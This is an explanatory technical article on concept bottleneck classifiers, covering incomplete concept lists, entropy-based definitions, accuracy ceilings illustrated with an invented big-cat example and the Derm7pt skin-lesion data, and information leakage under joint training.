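# Concept incompleteness: what a concept-based classifier can do when its concepts cannot separate two classes

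## How a classifier decides through named concepts

A concept-based classifier assigns an input to a class using features that people can name. Given a photograph of an animal, it first estimates whether the coat has stripes, whether the animal has claws and so on, and then picks a species from those estimates alone. The classifier works in two steps so that a person can inspect the estimates. Researchers call the list of features incomplete if it is too short to distinguish two classes, as when two species have the same value for every feature.

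These features are called concepts. A concept is a feature of the input that people can name and label, such as "striped coat", and an input's concept profile is the full list of its concept values. Researchers built concept-based classifiers for faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks that predicted labels directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach inside a modern neural network, and most later work starts from this version, the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on such models, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

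### Two parts and a bottleneck

A CBM consists of a detector $g$ and a label predictor $f$. The detector takes an image $x$ and returns one value for each of $k$ concepts. The label predictor takes those $k$ values and returns a class, so the whole prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Koh and colleagues built such a classifier from an ordinary image network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. Each training image needs concept labels and a class label, but the trained classifier needs only the image. The concept detector is usually a large network and the label predictor a small one. To predict bird species, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer that scores each species by a weighted sum of the concept values, and anyone can look up the weights.

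In early work, experts supplied the concept lists and the labels. Many newer systems use a language model to propose concepts and a model trained on paired images and text to detect them, as Knab and colleagues describe. This makes a long list easy to produce, but the list may still lack a concept the classifier needs.

The word "bottleneck" covers two statements that are worth keeping apart. One concerns the model: the predicted class depends on the image only through the predicted concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, call this the defining constraint of a CBM, and it holds by construction, because $f$ has no other input. The other statement concerns the world, and it is much stronger: the true class depends on the image only through the true concepts. Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAP*,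 name it "concept sufficiency" and write it as

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid c^{\star}(x)),$$

where $c^{\star}(x)$ is the profile of true concept values for the image. Someone who already knows all the true values would then learn nothing more about the class by looking at the picture. No architecture can make this true. It is a fact about the list of concepts and the classes, and a CBM takes it for granted. When it fails, Knab and colleagues note, information about the class either gets lost at the bottleneck or slips through it in ways that make the concepts harder to interpret.

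### Hard and soft concepts

For each concept, a detector computes a real number, the logit, rather than a yes or no. The logistic function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns the logit into a probability, which might be 0.87 for "striped coat". The designer then decides what to pass to the next stage of the classifier.

The label predictor receives soft concepts as scores, either probabilities or raw logits. Koh and colleagues used this encoding, and Knab and colleagues found continuous values in most of the models they reviewed. The label predictor receives hard concepts as yes or no, usually after a cutoff at 0.5, so 0.87 and 0.99 both become "yes". The hard models in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) work this way.

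Rounding a concept score to 0 or 1 discards the detector's uncertainty. Coats scored 0.51 and 0.99 for stripes both become 1, although the second is better evidence for a tiger. But an unrounded score can also carry information unrelated to stripes. Leakage is information in the predicted concept values that the true concept values don't contain.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training modes, which differ in what the label predictor learns from.

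In independent training, the detector learns to predict concept labels from images, and the label predictor separately learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. When the classifier is used, the label predictor instead receives the detector's output, which contains errors that were not in the label predictor's training data.

Sequential training begins with the same detector. The label predictor then learns from the detector's predictions, so it can adapt to them, for instance by giving less weight to a concept that the detector often gets wrong.

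Joint training fits both parts at once and minimises a weighted sum, over the training images, of the class error and the concept errors:

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g(x),\, c\big).$$

Here $L_Y$ measures how far the predicted class is from the true one, and $L_{C_j}$ does the same for concept $j$. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept errors. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the concept errors stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. Unlike sequential training, joint training also uses the class error to update the detector, which can shift its concept values if that improves the class prediction.

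On bird photographs the choice made a visible difference:

| Training mode | Label predictor learns from | Wrong species | Wrong concept values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | true concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | predicted concepts | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | predicted concepts, which adapt to the class | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | – | 17.5% | – |

Joint training closes most of the gap to the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task, but a modified concept may no longer quite match its name.

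The other task was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays on a four-step scale, using ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Here the bottleneck did not increase the error. The typical error (root mean squared error, in grades) was 0.418 for joint and sequential training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for the ordinary network. Radiologists use these same findings to assess the grade, which gave this list an advantage over a list of bird attributes.

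### Correcting a concept by hand

Intervention sets a CBM apart from a network that only reports concepts alongside its prediction. A person using the CBM can replace a predicted concept value with the correct one, and the label predictor computes the class again without any retraining. If the detector mistakes a blemish on an x-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can set "bone spur" to no and see whether the diagnosis changes.

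If the concepts are yes-or-no values or probabilities, the person writes in 1 or 0. Logits have no natural value for "certainly yes", so Koh and colleagues set the logit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training data for a yes and to the 5th for a no. They suspected that this workaround partly explained why interventions worked less well on their sequential and joint bird models. When they connected the label predictor of a joint model to probabilities instead, interventions worked better, but the error without intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

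On the knee x-rays, correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best once all ten were correct, which makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true concept values. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ did slightly worse after correction than before it, because its concept values had drifted so far from what their names meant that the true values were the wrong input for its label predictor.

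These experiments somewhat overstate how well the method works. They simulated the person by looking up the stored labels, so the corrections never included a misjudged wing colour. Real users also correct only a few concepts out of what may be hundreds. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting some concepts while others stay wrong can make the prediction worse.

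Interventions also can only change the values of concepts on the list. If a radiologist notices a telling feature that the list doesn't include, they have no way to enter it.

### Three collections of images

Much of the evidence on incomplete concept lists comes from a few public datasets, and how their makers labelled the concepts matters a great deal.

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled for 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker labelled each photograph, and the labels are noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that hold for at least ten species. Most later work uses this version, in which all photographs of a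 species have the same labels, including those where a branch hides the wing. Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels with the original ones and found agreement on only about 82% of image-concept pairs.

CUB's concepts are complete when labelled by species but incomplete when labelled by individual photograph. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats the 112-concept version as complete, because the species-level profile determines the species perfectly. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete, referring to the labels of individual photographs. To study a list that is certainly too short, Marcou and colleagues cut the 112 concepts to 22.

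Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) introduced, contains 37,322 photographs of 50 animal classes, with 85 attributes. The attributes were labelled by class from the start, so all photographs of a class share the same labels, and each class has its own profile. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes the shared labels as a limitation of the dataset. Marcou and colleagues made an incomplete version of AwA2 as well, with 9 concepts.

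Derm7pt is a medical collection of 1,011 cases, each with a photograph of a skin lesion taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Its concepts are the seven criteria of a 1998 checklist for recognising melanoma. According to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021), three are major (an atypical pigment network, a blue-white haze and an atypical pattern of blood vessels) and four are minor. Each case also has one of five diagnoses, including melanoma and nevus, the common mole (*Graph-Based Intercategory and Intermodality Network for Multilabel Classification and Melanoma Diagnosis*, 2021). Because these labels describe individual lesions, the labelling scheme allows two lesions to have the same seven values but different diagnoses.

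### Tigers, leopards and jaguars

A small invented example makes the difficulty easier to see than any of these datasets. Suppose a CBM has to classify 1,000 photographs, each of one big cat: 500 show tigers, 300 leopards and 200 jaguars. Its list has five concepts, and the animals have these profiles:

| | Photographs | Striped coat | Spotted coat | Four legs | Claws | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
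| Tiger | 500 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Leopard | 300 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Jaguar | 200 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose also that the detector makes no mistakes, so that every predicted concept value is the true one.

Tigers have a unique profile, and the label predictor needs only "striped coat" to identify them. Leopards and jaguars share a profile, although people who know the animals can tell them apart by their rosettes, the broken rings of dark fur on the coat. Many of a jaguar's rosettes have small spots inside them, while a leopard's generally do not. In the example, these spots are clearly visible in the photographs but are not on the list of concepts.

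Concept sufficiency therefore fails here. The chance that an animal is a jaguar is close to 1 given a photograph of a jaguar, but only 200 in 500, or 0.4, given just the jaguar's five concept values. Every leopard's concept values also give a 0.4 chance that the animal is a jaguar.

Knab and colleagues count it among the advantages of a CBM that a user can trace a mistake to either a wrongly detected concept or bad reasoning from correct ones. When this model calls a jaguar a leopard, all five concept values are right, so a user who checks them has nothing to correct. The label predictor is not at fault either, because no rule can give different answers to two identical rows of the table. Better photographs, a larger detector or more training on the same five concepts would leave the rows identical and so would not fix the mistake.

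The classifier must still do something with each of the 500 spotted cats. It could name the more common species, decline to answer, or refer the photograph to someone who knows cats. Its makers could also add concepts to the list, or give the label predictor information that the list leaves out. Each option has a drawback.

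## When two classes share the same concepts: the definition and the accuracy limit

In the big-cat example, the five concepts don't determine whether 500 of the 1,000 photographs show a leopard or a jaguar. One common measure of this ambiguity, from information theory, is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the concepts are known. Another, found by counting photographs, is the highest accuracy that any rule can reach from the concepts alone. Researchers differ on when a concept list counts as incomplete.

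### Two definitions of an incomplete list

Both definitions in current use rely on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let $X$ stand for a randomly chosen image, $Y$ for its class and $C$ for its profile of true concept values. The entropy of the class is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y),$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of images in class $y$ and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero if all images belong to one class, and 1 bit if there are two equally common classes. The big cats, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, have an entropy of about 1.49 bits.

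The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the class that remains, on average, for someone who knows the concept profile:

$$H(Y \mid C) = \sum_{c} P(c)\, H(Y \mid C = c).$$

The striped profile leaves no uncertainty, because only tigers have it. The spotted profile covers half of the photographs and leaves a 0.6 chance of a leopard and a 0.4 chance of a jaguar, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.97$, or about 0.49 bits. So the five concepts supply 1 of the original 1.49 bits, all from whether the coat is striped or spotted.

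Verghese and colleagues call a concept set incomplete when it cannot fully explain the class, which they express as $H(Y \mid C) > 0$. The big-cat list is incomplete by this standard, and so is any list that leaves the class undetermined for even a few inputs.

A narrower definition comes from Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Here a list is complete if $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is close to zero. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is

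$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C).$$

It measures how much someone who already knows the profile would still learn about the class from the image. When it is zero, the list satisfies what Nahiduzzaman and colleagues call concept sufficiency.

The two definitions are closely related. If the image fixes the concept values, then knowing the image and the profile is the same as knowing the image, so $H(Y \mid X, C) = H(Y \mid X)$. Rearranging gives

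$$H(Y \mid C) = I(Y; X \mid C) + H(Y \mid X).$$

The uncertainty about the class that remains once the concepts are known therefore has two parts. $I(Y; X \mid C)$ is the information about the class that is in the image but not in the concepts. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains even when the full image is known.

In the original example every photograph clearly shows whether there are small spots inside the rosettes, so the image leaves no doubt. Suppose instead that some of the spotted cats stood too far from the camera for anyone to see those small spots, and that these unclear photographs show leopards and jaguars in the usual ratio of three to two. The numbers then change as follows, in bits:

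| Unclear photographs of spotted cats | $H(Y \mid C)$ | $I(Y; X \mid C)$ | $H(Y \mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 100 of 500 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| all 500 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

The definitions disagree in the bottom row. The list is incomplete under Verghese and colleagues' definition, because leopards and jaguars still share a profile, but complete under Espinosa Zarlenga's, because the photographs contain nothing more that could separate the two species.

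Adding a concept to the list, such as "small spots inside the rosettes", can recover at most $I(Y; X \mid C)$, because the concept's detector uses only the image. Reducing $H(Y \mid X)$ requires evidence beyond the original image, such as a closer photograph or the continent where the photo was taken, since wild jaguars live only in the Americas and wild leopards only in Africa and Asia.

The definitions coincide in the theory of Verghese and colleagues. They assume that the known and unknown concepts together determine the class, and that an ideal model could read all of them from the image, which makes $H(Y \mid X)$ zero. Their synthetic experiments drop the first assumption by adding random noise to the score that decides each label, so even a list of every relevant concept would leave some doubt about the class. Taken literally, their definition makes every concept list for that task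 incomplete.

The equation also requires concept values to depend only on the image, which is not true of some datasets. In the bird dataset CUB, species-level labels assign the same features to every photograph of a species, even when a feature is hidden. Espinosa Zarlenga describes this version of CUB as complete by construction, and $H(Y \mid C)$ is zero, but a detector cannot see the hidden features.

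Neither definition measures how incomplete a list is. Verghese and colleagues measured this with the ratio of $H(Y \mid C)$ to $H(Y)$, which is about 0.33 for the big cats. To estimate the ratio on CUB, they drew 210 sets of 50 attributes from the dataset's labels for individual photographs. For each set, they trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the true attribute values, then divided its loss by that of a classifier that knows only how common each species is. The estimates for the 80 sets they kept for their experiments ranged from 0.597 to 0.863. This method tends to overstate the missing information, because a linear classifier trained on limited data will not use all the information in the attributes. Verghese and colleagues therefore present the result as a relative measure, not a literal fraction of the information.

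### The highest accuracy the concepts allow

Since a rule that reads only the concepts must give the same answer for every image with the same profile, it does best by naming the most common class in each profile. If $n_{c,y}$ is the number of images with profile $c$ and class $y$, and $N$ is the number of all images, the accuracy ceiling is

$$\text{acc}^{*} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c} \max_{y}\, n_{c,y}.$$

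Guessing at random within a profile cannot give higher expected accuracy than always picking the profile's most common class, because the expected accuracy of a random guess is a weighted average of the accuracies from always picking each class.

For the big cats, the most accurate rule labels the striped profile "tiger" and the spotted profile "leopard". It classifies all 500 tigers and all 300 leopards correctly but mislabels every jaguar as a leopard, so the accuracy limit is $(500 + 300)/1{,}000 = 80\%$. A conservationist counting jaguars might prefer to label every spotted cat "jaguar", although that rule is only 70% accurate.

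The ceiling is 100% exactly when the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ is zero, because both require every profile to belong to a single class. Otherwise, one can change without the other. Suppose the list gained a concept that 100 of the leopards have and no jaguar has. A user could then trust the classifier's answers for those 100 leopards, while the other 400 spotted cats would split evenly between the two species. The conditional entropy would fall from 0.49 to 0.40 bits, but the ceiling would stay at 80%, because the best rule already called those 100 cats leopards.

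We can calculate the accuracy limit for the image in the same way. With 100 unclear photographs, a perfect reader of images would identify all 500 tigers and the 400 clearly visible spotted cats. It would call the unclear ones leopards, which would be correct for 60 of them, so its accuracy would be 96%. Of the 20 points that the concept list loses in this version of the example, better concepts could recover 16, but no classifier could recover the other 4 from these photographs.

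### A score relative to an ordinary network

Nobody knows what a perfect reader of bird photographs or skin images would achieve. A practical substitute is the accuracy of an ordinary network trained without concepts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, built a completeness score on this comparison:

$$\eta = \frac{a_C - a_r}{a_f - a_r}.$$

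Here $a_C$ is the best accuracy any classifier can reach from the concept scores, $a_f$ is the accuracy of the ordinary network and $a_r$ is the accuracy of random prediction. A score of 1 means that a classifier using only the concepts can match the network's accuracy, and a score of 0 means that it can do no better than chance.

Suppose an ordinary network reaches 95% accuracy on the big cats. With $a_C = 0.80$ and a random choice among three species, so that $a_r = 1/3$, the score is $0.467/0.617$, or about 0.76. But "random prediction" is ambiguous when the classes differ in size. Always answering "tiger" gives 50% accuracy without using the concepts, and with $a_r = 1/2$ the score falls to 0.67. The higher baseline fits the purpose better, because with $a_r = 1/3$ a label predictor that always answered "tiger" would score 0.27 even if the concepts were useless.

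The score also depends on the ordinary network's accuracy, which appears in the denominator. If that network reached only 90%, the same five concepts would score 0.82 instead of 0.76, even though they are no more informative. Completeness scores are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same network and baseline.

Yeh and colleagues designed the score to explain existing networks. Their concepts are directions in a network's internal activations. An algorithm finds these directions, and people then try to interpret them. To estimate $a_C$, Yeh and colleagues trained a small network to convert the concept scores back into activations, then passed the result through the remaining layers of the original network. They note that the score can also describe a dataset without reference to a particular model.

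One of their examples shows that a list of concepts can be missing only one and still give no information about the class. Take $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts, each equally likely to be yes or no, and let the class depend on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. Someone who knows all $m$ values knows the class, but someone who is missing one can only guess, because that value decides whether the total is odd or even. The score is 1 for the full list and 0 with any one concept missing, so it can't be calculated by adding up a separate contribution from each concept.

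Yeh and colleagues tested four concepts on film reviews, using a network that classified reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The concepts scored 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy when the baseline is a coin flip. This result is less striking than "four concepts" suggests, because the method records a graded score for each concept in every ten-word stretch of a review, which provides far more information than four yes-or-no answers about the whole text.

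### Counting the conflicts in Derm7pt

The profiles and counts in the big-cat example are invented. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, did the same count on real medical data, the 1,011 skin lesions of Derm7pt. They used the seven checklist criteria as concepts and classified each lesion as melanoma or not.

Their method comes from rough set theory, a framework that Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982 for data whose descriptions are too coarse to settle every case. It starts with the indiscernibility relation, which contains every pair of images that have the same value for all seven criteria:

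$$\text{IND}(C) = \{(x, x') : a_i(x) = a_i(x') \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 7\},$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the value of criterion $i$ for image $x$. The relation sorts the images into groups, one for each concept profile that occurs. A profile is consistent if all its images have the same diagnosis and inconsistent if they do not. The images with consistent profiles form the positive region, and the remaining images form the boundary region. Among the big cats, the 500 tigers would be the positive region and the 500 spotted cats the boundary region.

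The criteria in Derm7pt have between two and eight possible values each, which allows 8,640 different profiles, but only 305 occur. Nápoles and colleagues found that 50 of these (16.4%) are inconsistent. Because the inconsistent profiles tend to be common, they cover 306 images (30.3% of the dataset). The other 705 images are in the positive region.

These counts imply that no rule using only the seven annotated criteria can classify more than 92.1% of the images correctly. The proof is the same as for the big cats. Such a rule gives the same diagnosis to every image with the same profile. It can therefore classify all 705 images in the positive region correctly, but in each inconsistent profile it can classify at most the images with the more common diagnosis correctly. Those images total 226 over the 50 inconsistent profiles, so the rule can classify at most $705 + 226 = 931$ of the 1,011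 images correctly and must misclassify at least 80. A rule that picks the majority diagnosis in every profile reaches this limit.

The accuracy ceiling is 92.1%, but answering "not melanoma" every time already gives 75.1%. Melanomas are also more than twice as likely as other lesions to have a profile that occurs with another diagnosis (136 of 252, or 54.0%, against 170 of 759, or 22.4%).

Signs that should raise suspicion are more common in the boundary images than in the rest. Irregular dots and globules appear in 79% of the boundary images and 29% of the others, and irregular streaks in 39% and 19%. The largest group, with 154 of the 306 boundary images, is lesions with irregular dots and globules but no blue-white haze. About 36% of such lesions are melanomas, compared with 73% when the haze is also present.

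Some of the 50 inconsistent profiles lean clearly towards one diagnosis, and on average the less common diagnosis makes up 31% of a profile's images. Nine profiles are split evenly, but these contain very few images. Of the five that Nápoles and colleagues list, one has two melanomas and two other lesions, and the other four each have one melanoma and one other lesion.

They also show photographs of two lesions with the same profile, a melanoma and a seborrhoeic keratosis, which is a harmless growth. According to the labels, both lack every feature on the checklist except hairpin-shaped blood vessels. The lesions look quite different, though. The keratosis is waxy and yellow-brown, while the melanoma is asymmetrical, with extensive red colour and irregular bleeding. Nápoles and colleagues suspect that some of the labels are wrong. They think the melanoma has irregular pigmentation and irregular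 vessels, but say dermatologists would have to confirm this. If so, the seven existing criteria would separate the pair.

The count of 80 unavoidable errors uses only the labels, so it reflects the total uncertainty that $H(Y \mid C)$ describes but can't separate its sources. Some of the errors may come from features that the checklist leaves out, some from lesions that no photograph could identify, and some from annotation mistakes.

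### Where the ceiling applies

The accuracy limit of 92.1% on the full dataset is strict for a hard CBM with a perfect detector. Nápoles and colleagues conclude that it applies to every CBM with hard concepts, which goes further than their proof. The proof covers rules that give the same answer to any two images with the same annotated profile, whereas a CBM uses the values its detector predicts. A detector that makes mistakes can predict different values for two such images, and in their experiments the best detectors got only about 70% of the concept values right. Even hard values can then leak information about the diagnosis, and soft scores can leak much more.

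The other limit is that many profiles that look consistent in this dataset may turn out to include both classes when new patients are added. A profile that occurs only once is automatically consistent, because its single image belongs to only one class. The 1,011 images are spread over 305 profiles, an average of only 3.3 each.

The big cats show how large this effect can be. The best rule classifies 60% of spotted cats correctly. Someone who did not know this and had only three photographs of spotted cats would estimate the ceiling from the share belonging to the more common species. The estimate is 100% if all three show the same species, which has a probability of 0.28, and 67% otherwise. On average it is 76%, compared with the true 60%. Small profiles always bias the estimate upward, so the 92.1% is exact for the images in Derm7pt but probably too high for future patients.

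CUB shows the same problem in a more extreme form. The species-level labels give a ceiling of 100%. With the labels for individual photographs, few images are likely to match on all 112 concepts, so counting by profile would also give a ceiling near 100%, but only because nearly every image would have its own profile.

Saralajew and colleagues instead tested prediction on new images. They trained three kinds of classifier on the true concept values of individual photographs and measured how often each predicted the right species for unseen photographs. The best, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy. The true limit could be higher, because the classifiers had limited data and noisy labels to learn from, and Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as the centre of a range. Counting by profile overestimates the limit, while a trained classifier underestimates it, so with many concepts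 and few images per profile the true limit can lie anywhere in a wide gap between the two estimates.

### Removing the conflicting images

Nápoles and colleagues argue that a CBM should not learn from images that pair the same concepts with different diagnoses. They considered asking experts to relabel the images, which is expensive and may produce new disagreements. They also considered adding concepts, which would require new labels for the whole dataset. They chose to remove images instead, and compared two ways of doing it.

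Symmetric removal deletes every image with an inconsistent profile, whatever its diagnosis. Asymmetric removal deletes the non-melanoma images with those profiles but keeps the melanomas, on the grounds that a missed melanoma does more harm than a false alarm.

| | Full dataset | Symmetric removal | Asymmetric removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,011 | 705 | 841 |
| Melanomas | 252 | 116 | 252 |
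| Other lesions | 759 | 589 | 589 |
| Accuracy ceiling | 92.1% | 100% | 100% |

The last entry in the table differs from the ceiling of 83.2% that Nápoles and colleagues give after asymmetric removal. By their own definition, the remaining data are fully consistent, because only melanomas remain in the profiles that used to be mixed, yet they describe these data as partly inconsistent. Their figure is $841/1{,}011$, the share of images that remain. It is also the accuracy, on the full dataset, of a rule that calls every mixed profile a melanoma. That rule misses no melanoma and raises 170 false alarms.

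They then trained hard CBMs with 19 different image networks as detectors. After symmetric removal, the best model diagnosed 90% of the test images correctly. But 83.5% of the images in the filtered dataset are not melanomas, so a model could score about that well by never diagnosing melanoma, and three of the 19 models scored lower. After asymmetric removal, the best accuracy was 85%, and 70% of the images in that dataset are not melanomas. Nápoles and colleagues warn against comparing the two results, since the test images differ. They trained no model on the full dataset, so we can't tell from these results how close a real classifier comes to 92.1%.

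Filtering raises the accuracy limit by changing the test set. In the big-cat example, symmetric removal would delete all 500 spotted cats and leave only tigers, which any classifier could label perfectly. Asymmetric removal in favour of jaguars would delete the 300 leopards, so the rule "spotted means jaguar" would always be right on the remaining photographs. On the original photographs, the same rule would mislabel every leopard.

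New patients can have lesions with mixed profiles, which make up three in ten lesions in the full dataset. Symmetric removal leaves none of these lesions in the training data, and asymmetric removal leaves only the melanomas.

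## Predicting anyway, by base rates or by leaked information

Nápoles and colleagues deleted skin lesion images with conflicting profiles from their dataset, but a finished classifier can still be given such images. If it has to name a class for every image, it can use base rates and name the most common class among images with the same profile, but it will then misclassify every image outside that majority. It can also use leakage, which is information in the predicted concept values that the true values don't contain. Leakage can give the right class for all of those images, but for a reason that the concept names don't describe.

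### Calling every spotted cat a leopard

With hard concepts, the most accurate answer for the 500 spotted cats is "leopard", which is right for the 300 leopards (60%) and wrong for the 200 jaguars.

The explanation is also the same for both species: a spotted coat, four legs, claws and a long tail. These values are already correct, so a zoologist who suspects a mistake has nothing to correct by intervening. If the classifier displays class probabilities and is well calibrated, it will show 0.6 for "leopard" instead of 0.99, which is a useful warning but is the same for leopards and jaguars.

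Suppose that each wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and each right answer carries none. Always answering "leopard" then gives an average penalty of $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ per spotted cat. Answering "leopard" at random 60% of the time, to match the species ratio, would identify some jaguars, but it would be right for only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the spotted cats and give an average penalty of 4.8. Always answering "jaguar" gives an average penalty of 6, and becomes the better choice only if the penalty for missing a jaguar is more than 15 while the penalty for missing a leopard is still 10.

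These figures depend on the mix of species. If someone uses the same classifier in a place where 80% of the spotted cats are jaguars, it will still call them all leopards, and the cost will double to 8 per spotted cat, whereas answering "jaguar" would cost only 2. The concept values can't show that the answer should change, because a spotted cat has the same profile in both places. If spotted cats still make up half of the photographs, even a complete log of the predicted concepts will look normal. The only way to notice the change is to find out the true species in some of the new photographs.

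Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this failure because it weights each species by its number of photographs. The classifier gets 80% of the original 1,000 photographs right. Adding 9,000 tiger photographs raises its accuracy to 98%, but its accuracy on jaguars is still zero. Accuracy averaged over the three species is 67% in both cases.

In medicine, the rarer class is often the dangerous one. Suppose a classifier for the Derm7pt skin lesions used only two criteria: irregular dots and globules, and a blue-white haze. If it predicted by base rates, it would label every lesion with the dots and globules but no haze "not melanoma", although more than a third of these lesions are melanomas.

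### A tail score that gives away the species

Soft concepts give the label predictor more information. Suppose the detector scores "long tail" at about 0.93 for every leopard and about 0.81 for every jaguar. In the example, the true value is yes for both species, and both scores are far above the usual cutoff of 0.5. But a label predictor that answers "leopard" above 0.87 and "jaguar" below it will classify all 500 spotted cats correctly. Accuracy on the full collection rises from 80% to 100%, which is higher than any rule could reach from the true concepts.

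A user who looks up why the classifier said "jaguar" will find a spotted coat and a score of 0.81 for "long tail". The user will naturally take the score to mean that the detector is fairly sure the animal has a long tail. The animal does have one, but so do leopards, so a long tail is no reason to call it a jaguar. The gap between 0.81 and 0.93 might come from the small spots inside the rosettes, the exact length of the tail, or the kind of forest in the background, and the score doesn't show which. The weights don't help either, because they make "long tail" the deciding feature between two species that share it.

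Correcting the score can also make a correct prediction wrong. If the user sees that the jaguar's tail is clearly long and raises the score from 0.81 to 1, the score crosses 0.87 and the answer changes from "jaguar" to "leopard". Verghese and colleagues call this kind of error intervention harm.

Leakage can involve more than one concept score. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a classifier for cats and dogs whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail. The detector could still score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor could then distinguish them just by comparing the two scores.

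### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

Researchers distinguish leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts. Write $C_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ for the predicted value and $I(A;B)$ for the mutual information between two quantities, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

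so the predicted value says more about the class than the true value does. Inter-concept leakage is

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j),$$

so the predicted value of one concept says more about another concept than its true value does.

The tail score has both task leakage and inter-concept leakage. All 1,000 cats have long tails, so the true value carries no information. Suppose tigers score 0.93, like leopards. The predicted value then separates jaguars from the other two species, so it carries 0.72 bits of information about the class. It also carries 0.24 bits about "spotted coat", because any cat that scores 0.81 must be spotted. The inter-concept leakage here is a by-product of the task leakage, and nobody trained the tail detector to look at coats.

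### Why joint training encourages leakage

Joint training minimises the class error plus $\lambda$ times the concept errors. When the list is incomplete, the class error cannot fall below a certain level without leakage, so a small distortion of the concept scores can reduce the class error by many times the concept penalty it adds. Havasi and colleagues make this argument in words, and we can roughly calculate the effect for the big cats.

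The usual penalty for both class and concept errors is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true answer. Without leakage, the label predictor does best on a spotted cat by giving "leopard" a probability of 0.6, which results in an average class penalty of 0.67. If the detector scores "long tail" at 0.99 for both species, the concept penalty for the tail is only 0.01.

If the scores move to 0.93 and 0.81, the average concept penalty rises by 0.12, to 0.13. A label predictor with a steep enough weight on the tail score can then give the right species a probability of 0.95, which lowers the class penalty by 0.62, to 0.05. The distortion therefore lowers the total whenever $\lambda$ is below about 5. The joint models of bird species that researchers trained in 2021 used a $\lambda$ of 0.01.

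A larger $\lambda$ does not necessarily prevent leakage, because the detector can leak through a smaller difference in scores. Scores of 0.99 for leopards and 0.97 for jaguars add less than 0.01 to the concept penalty. With a larger weight, the label predictor can separate them just as well, so this smaller distortion still lowers the total loss for any $\lambda$ up to about 76. In practice, noisy scores and limits on the weights stop the gap from shrinking forever. If the concept list were complete and the detector accurate, leakage would help little, since the true concepts would already bring the class penalty close to zero.

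Sequential training removes this incentive, because the detector is trained without class labels. Its scores may still differ between leopards and jaguars by accident, and the label predictor, which learns from those scores, can use the difference. In independent training, the label predictor learns only from true yes-or-no values, so it cannot learn a threshold at 0.87.

### Experiments from 2021 and 2022

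Researchers first showed the effect by removing concepts and finding that accuracy barely suffered. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used 36,369 knee x-rays and the ten findings from which radiologists grade arthritis. They trained models with only one finding in the bottleneck, repeated this for each of the ten, and compared the results with a predictor that received the true value of the same finding. The typical errors, in grades, were as follows:

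| | One finding (range over the ten) | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
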